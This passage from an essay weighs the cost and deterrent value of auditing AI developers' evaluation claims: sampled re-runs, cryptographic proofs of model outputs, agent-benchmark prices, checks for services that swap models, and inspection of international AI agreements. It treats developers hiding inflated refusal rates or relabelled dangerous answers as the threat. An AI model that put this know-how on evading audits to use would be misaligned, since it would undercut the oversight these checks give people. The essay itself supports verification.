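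Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than auditing every borrower who reports a low income, because the chance of an audit is enough to keep borrowers honest and fewer audits save both sides money. If the punishment for lying could be severe enough, the chance of an audit could fall almost to zero. In the refusal test, a single re-run has a 4.12% chance of exposing the inflated rate, which would be enough to deter the inflation if the penalty were 25 times the gain.

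Penalties are limited in practice. If releasing a model on time were worth $50 million, a $1 million fine could not deter a false report even if the developer were certain to be caught. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the prospect of losing customers. Very large penalties also do more harm when the verifier makes a mistake, which Townsend's model assumes never happens.

### Opponents who cheat only if they can get away with it

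Cryptographers have traditionally designed for opponents who follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or for malicious ones who will do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious opponents are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced an opponent in between, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be exposed. They think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats, who would be badly hurt by the embarrassment.

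Their methods guarantee honest participants at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat. One method lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, then uses the remaining copy. The deterrence factor is 50% with three copies and each bit of the input split into three random pieces, and about 90% with ten of each.

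A selective audit uses the same idea but gives a weaker guarantee, because its chance of detection depends on how much the developer cheats. An audit of 72 entries strongly deters a developer from inflating its refusal rate but barely deters it from relabelling a single nerve-agent recipe. Proofs of every answer and label would deter both.

Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger version in which a detected cheater learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. The two versions differ in the same way as a developer that keeps its gain after being caught and one that has to give it up.

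### What the refusal test would cost

Solberg's measurements of the Sable proof system can be used to estimate the cost of the refusal test for an open model with 32 billion weights. If each of the 10,000 prompts is 4,096 tokens long including its answer, a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour takes 1.86 seconds to run the model on one prompt and answer, and 92.5 seconds to prove that computation.

| Entries checked | Re-run | Prove |
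|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 cent | $0.45 |
| 72 | 9 cents | $4.63 |
| 10,000 | $13 | $642 |

The $13 covers reading a long prompt and generating only 16 tokens. Each further token takes about 37 milliseconds when the GPU handles one request at a time, so generating 140-token answers would raise the cost to about $45. A verifier who already has the answers could avoid most of the increase by running each recorded text through the model in a single pass. With Sable's integer arithmetic, a single pass should give the same bits as generating the text token by token.

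Proving all 10,000 entries would take one GPU almost 11 days. Putting four entries in each proof would reduce the cost to about $440. With one entry per proof, the files would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core 52 hours.

At these prices, a verifier with a suitable GPU should re-run everything, because the weights are public and the $13 it costs is less than the cost of deciding how many entries to sample. The 72 proofs make sense for a verifier who has no GPU, or who wants evidence that others can check later without one.

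### Why real audits cost more

Computing is often the cheapest part. Two engineers who spend a week setting up the test cost $10,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day each, which is more than 700 times as much as the re-runs. If the weights are secret, somebody also has to prepare an enclave or guard a room, inspect the software and negotiate a contract. The largest models need many GPUs at once and may not fit in an enclave.

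Testing an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools, costs much more per attempt than testing a model on a single prompt. *Video2World* (October 2026) reported the cost of testing coding agents on 222 tasks that involved building interactive simulations from videos. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each cost about $14 per attempt, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 and had the second-highest score. Testing nine agents on every task took about $9,700 in model provider fees and 1,044 hours of agent time.

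At $14 per attempt, seven re-runs cost about $100, 72 cost about $1,000 and 10,000 would cost $140,000. One attempt costs roughly 10,000 times as much as re-running one prompt in the refusal test. The difference in computing is smaller, because customers' prices include the provider's profit and overheads. A developer could also let a verifier replay recorded transcripts on the developer's servers, which should be cheaper than having the agent repeat every task.

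Prices vary a lot between tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, costs several hundred dollars for leading models. One run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. It also reports that one run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829.

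The cost of running an AI agent can depend as much on the harness, the software around the model, as on the model itself. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's set-up. A verifier trying to reproduce a developer's result can't switch to a cheaper harness, because that would change the test.

A sample of tasks can cost more than its share of the benchmark if it includes expensive ones. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of choosing 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark cost about $225, and the samples cost between $41 and $80, or 18% to 36% of that. A sample designed to find failures may also be unsuitable for estimating the overall success rate. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting the outcome of an attempt and stopping it early. This preserved agents' success rates and rankings well,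 but a verifier looking for an exact match needs the whole attempt.

Time can limit verification more than money does. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. An audit that finishes after the release is too late to stop it, though it can still deter false reports. Axios also reports that tests good enough to measure a model's hacking skills are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing.

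### Low-stakes benchmarks

Suppose a developer claims that a small open model solves 71% of the school mathematics problems in a test. A programmer who picked the model because of a false score would waste an afternoon, worth perhaps $200. If there is a 10% chance that the score is false and a 90% chance that re-running the test would reveal a false score, checking is worth $18. That amount would pay for the computing but not for an hour of the programmer's time.

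The programmer should therefore trust the developer's score or try the model on a few real problems. The developer can make the score more credible with little effort by publishing the questions, settings and answers, along with a script that repeats the test. A rival or a curious volunteer may then run the script, and everyone can use the result. Comparing the scores is enough here, and the outputs don't have to match bit for bit. Volunteers are less likely to repeat agent benchmarks that cost thousands of dollars, so readers will have to rely more on testimony for them.

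### Release decisions

A check can be worth much more when a false claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If there is a 1% chance that the claim is false, a 50% chance that the check would detect this, and $100 million of harm that detection would avoid, the check is worth $500,000. That is far more than the computing cost of even most agent tests, and it would pay for a lot of staff.

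For the refusal test, the verifier should re-run every prompt about weapons and a random sample of the rest, on the developer's premises or in an enclave. Exact matching is useful because it removes the developer's excuses for a mismatch. Most of the remaining budget should probably go on new prompts, attempted jailbreaks and people to read the answers, since the developer could have honestly run a poor test. The two sides should agree on access well before the model is ready, or the audit will use up the few days available.

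The developer should pay for verification because it profits from the release. To keep auditors independent, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors. Testimony is enough to justify delaying a release or adding safeguards, and questions such as why staff abandoned an earlier test can't be answered without it.

### Services with many customers

A company that secretly replaces its model with a cheaper one might cost each customer only a dollar a month. No customer would pay for an audit to prevent that, though a million customers would together lose $1 million a month. The company therefore has to provide the evidence itself and include the cost in its prices. Similarly, in Townsend's model, the insured person pays for an audit but can pass the cost on to the insurer through the terms of the contract.

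Proving every answer with Sable would multiply the computing required by about 50, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 5%. A service that gives a million answers a day would then produce 1,000 proofs daily. If it used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, about 300 randomly chosen proofs, less than a day's worth, would give a 95% chance of exposing it. An outsider would have to choose which answers to prove after the company had committed to them. Sable suits open models, but a company with secret weights would need a system that hides them or an enclave that signs each answer.

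Selective re-runs are cheaper if an auditor already has access to the weights. The company can log its batch sizes with almost no overhead or accept the slowdown of batch-invariant kernels. Either way, the company also benefits, because proof of which model is running can reveal tampering by its own staff, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

These checks show that customers get the same model as before, but not that it is still safe to use. Brundage and colleagues would combine automatic monitoring of the service with a fresh review after each major change and periodic deeper assessments. Someone who uses the model to plan dinners can trust the company without any of this evidence, but a bank that lets the model move money should ask for it in its contract.

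### Agreements between rival states

A government that secretly breaks an agreement to limit AI might gain a military advantage worth more than any penalty its rivals could impose (G/F > 1). If it kept that advantage after being exposed, no amount of inspection would deter it. Inspectors would need to find the violation early enough to prevent most of the gain.

Avenhaus analyses this problem for nuclear and chemical plants. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to detect any violation, but a state gains more the longer its violation goes undetected. Less thorough inspections during the year can reduce that gain by detecting the violation sooner. They are unnecessary if the penalty exceeds the gain from a whole year of cheating, because the state would then comply anyway. Similarly, a perfect re-run of an AI measurement six months later could be less useful than a rough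 one the next day.

Cankaya treats governments as covert adversaries that will comply only if cheating would probably be detected. This is a reason to require exact matches and to use network taps to help confirm that the logs are complete. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that statements signed by chips inside a rival's data centre are probably not enough against a government. It suggests adding sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. These measurements are coarse, but they reveal fewer secrets.

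Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then, because the openness needed to show compliance could make a state less secure. The equipment and the jointly inspected data centre would cost much more than the re-runs. The governments would have to pay for them, and splitting the bill would keep each side's inspectors from depending on the other for money. Each government's own statements would still be useful as a list of what to inspect, but its rivals would be unwise to rely on them for anything more.
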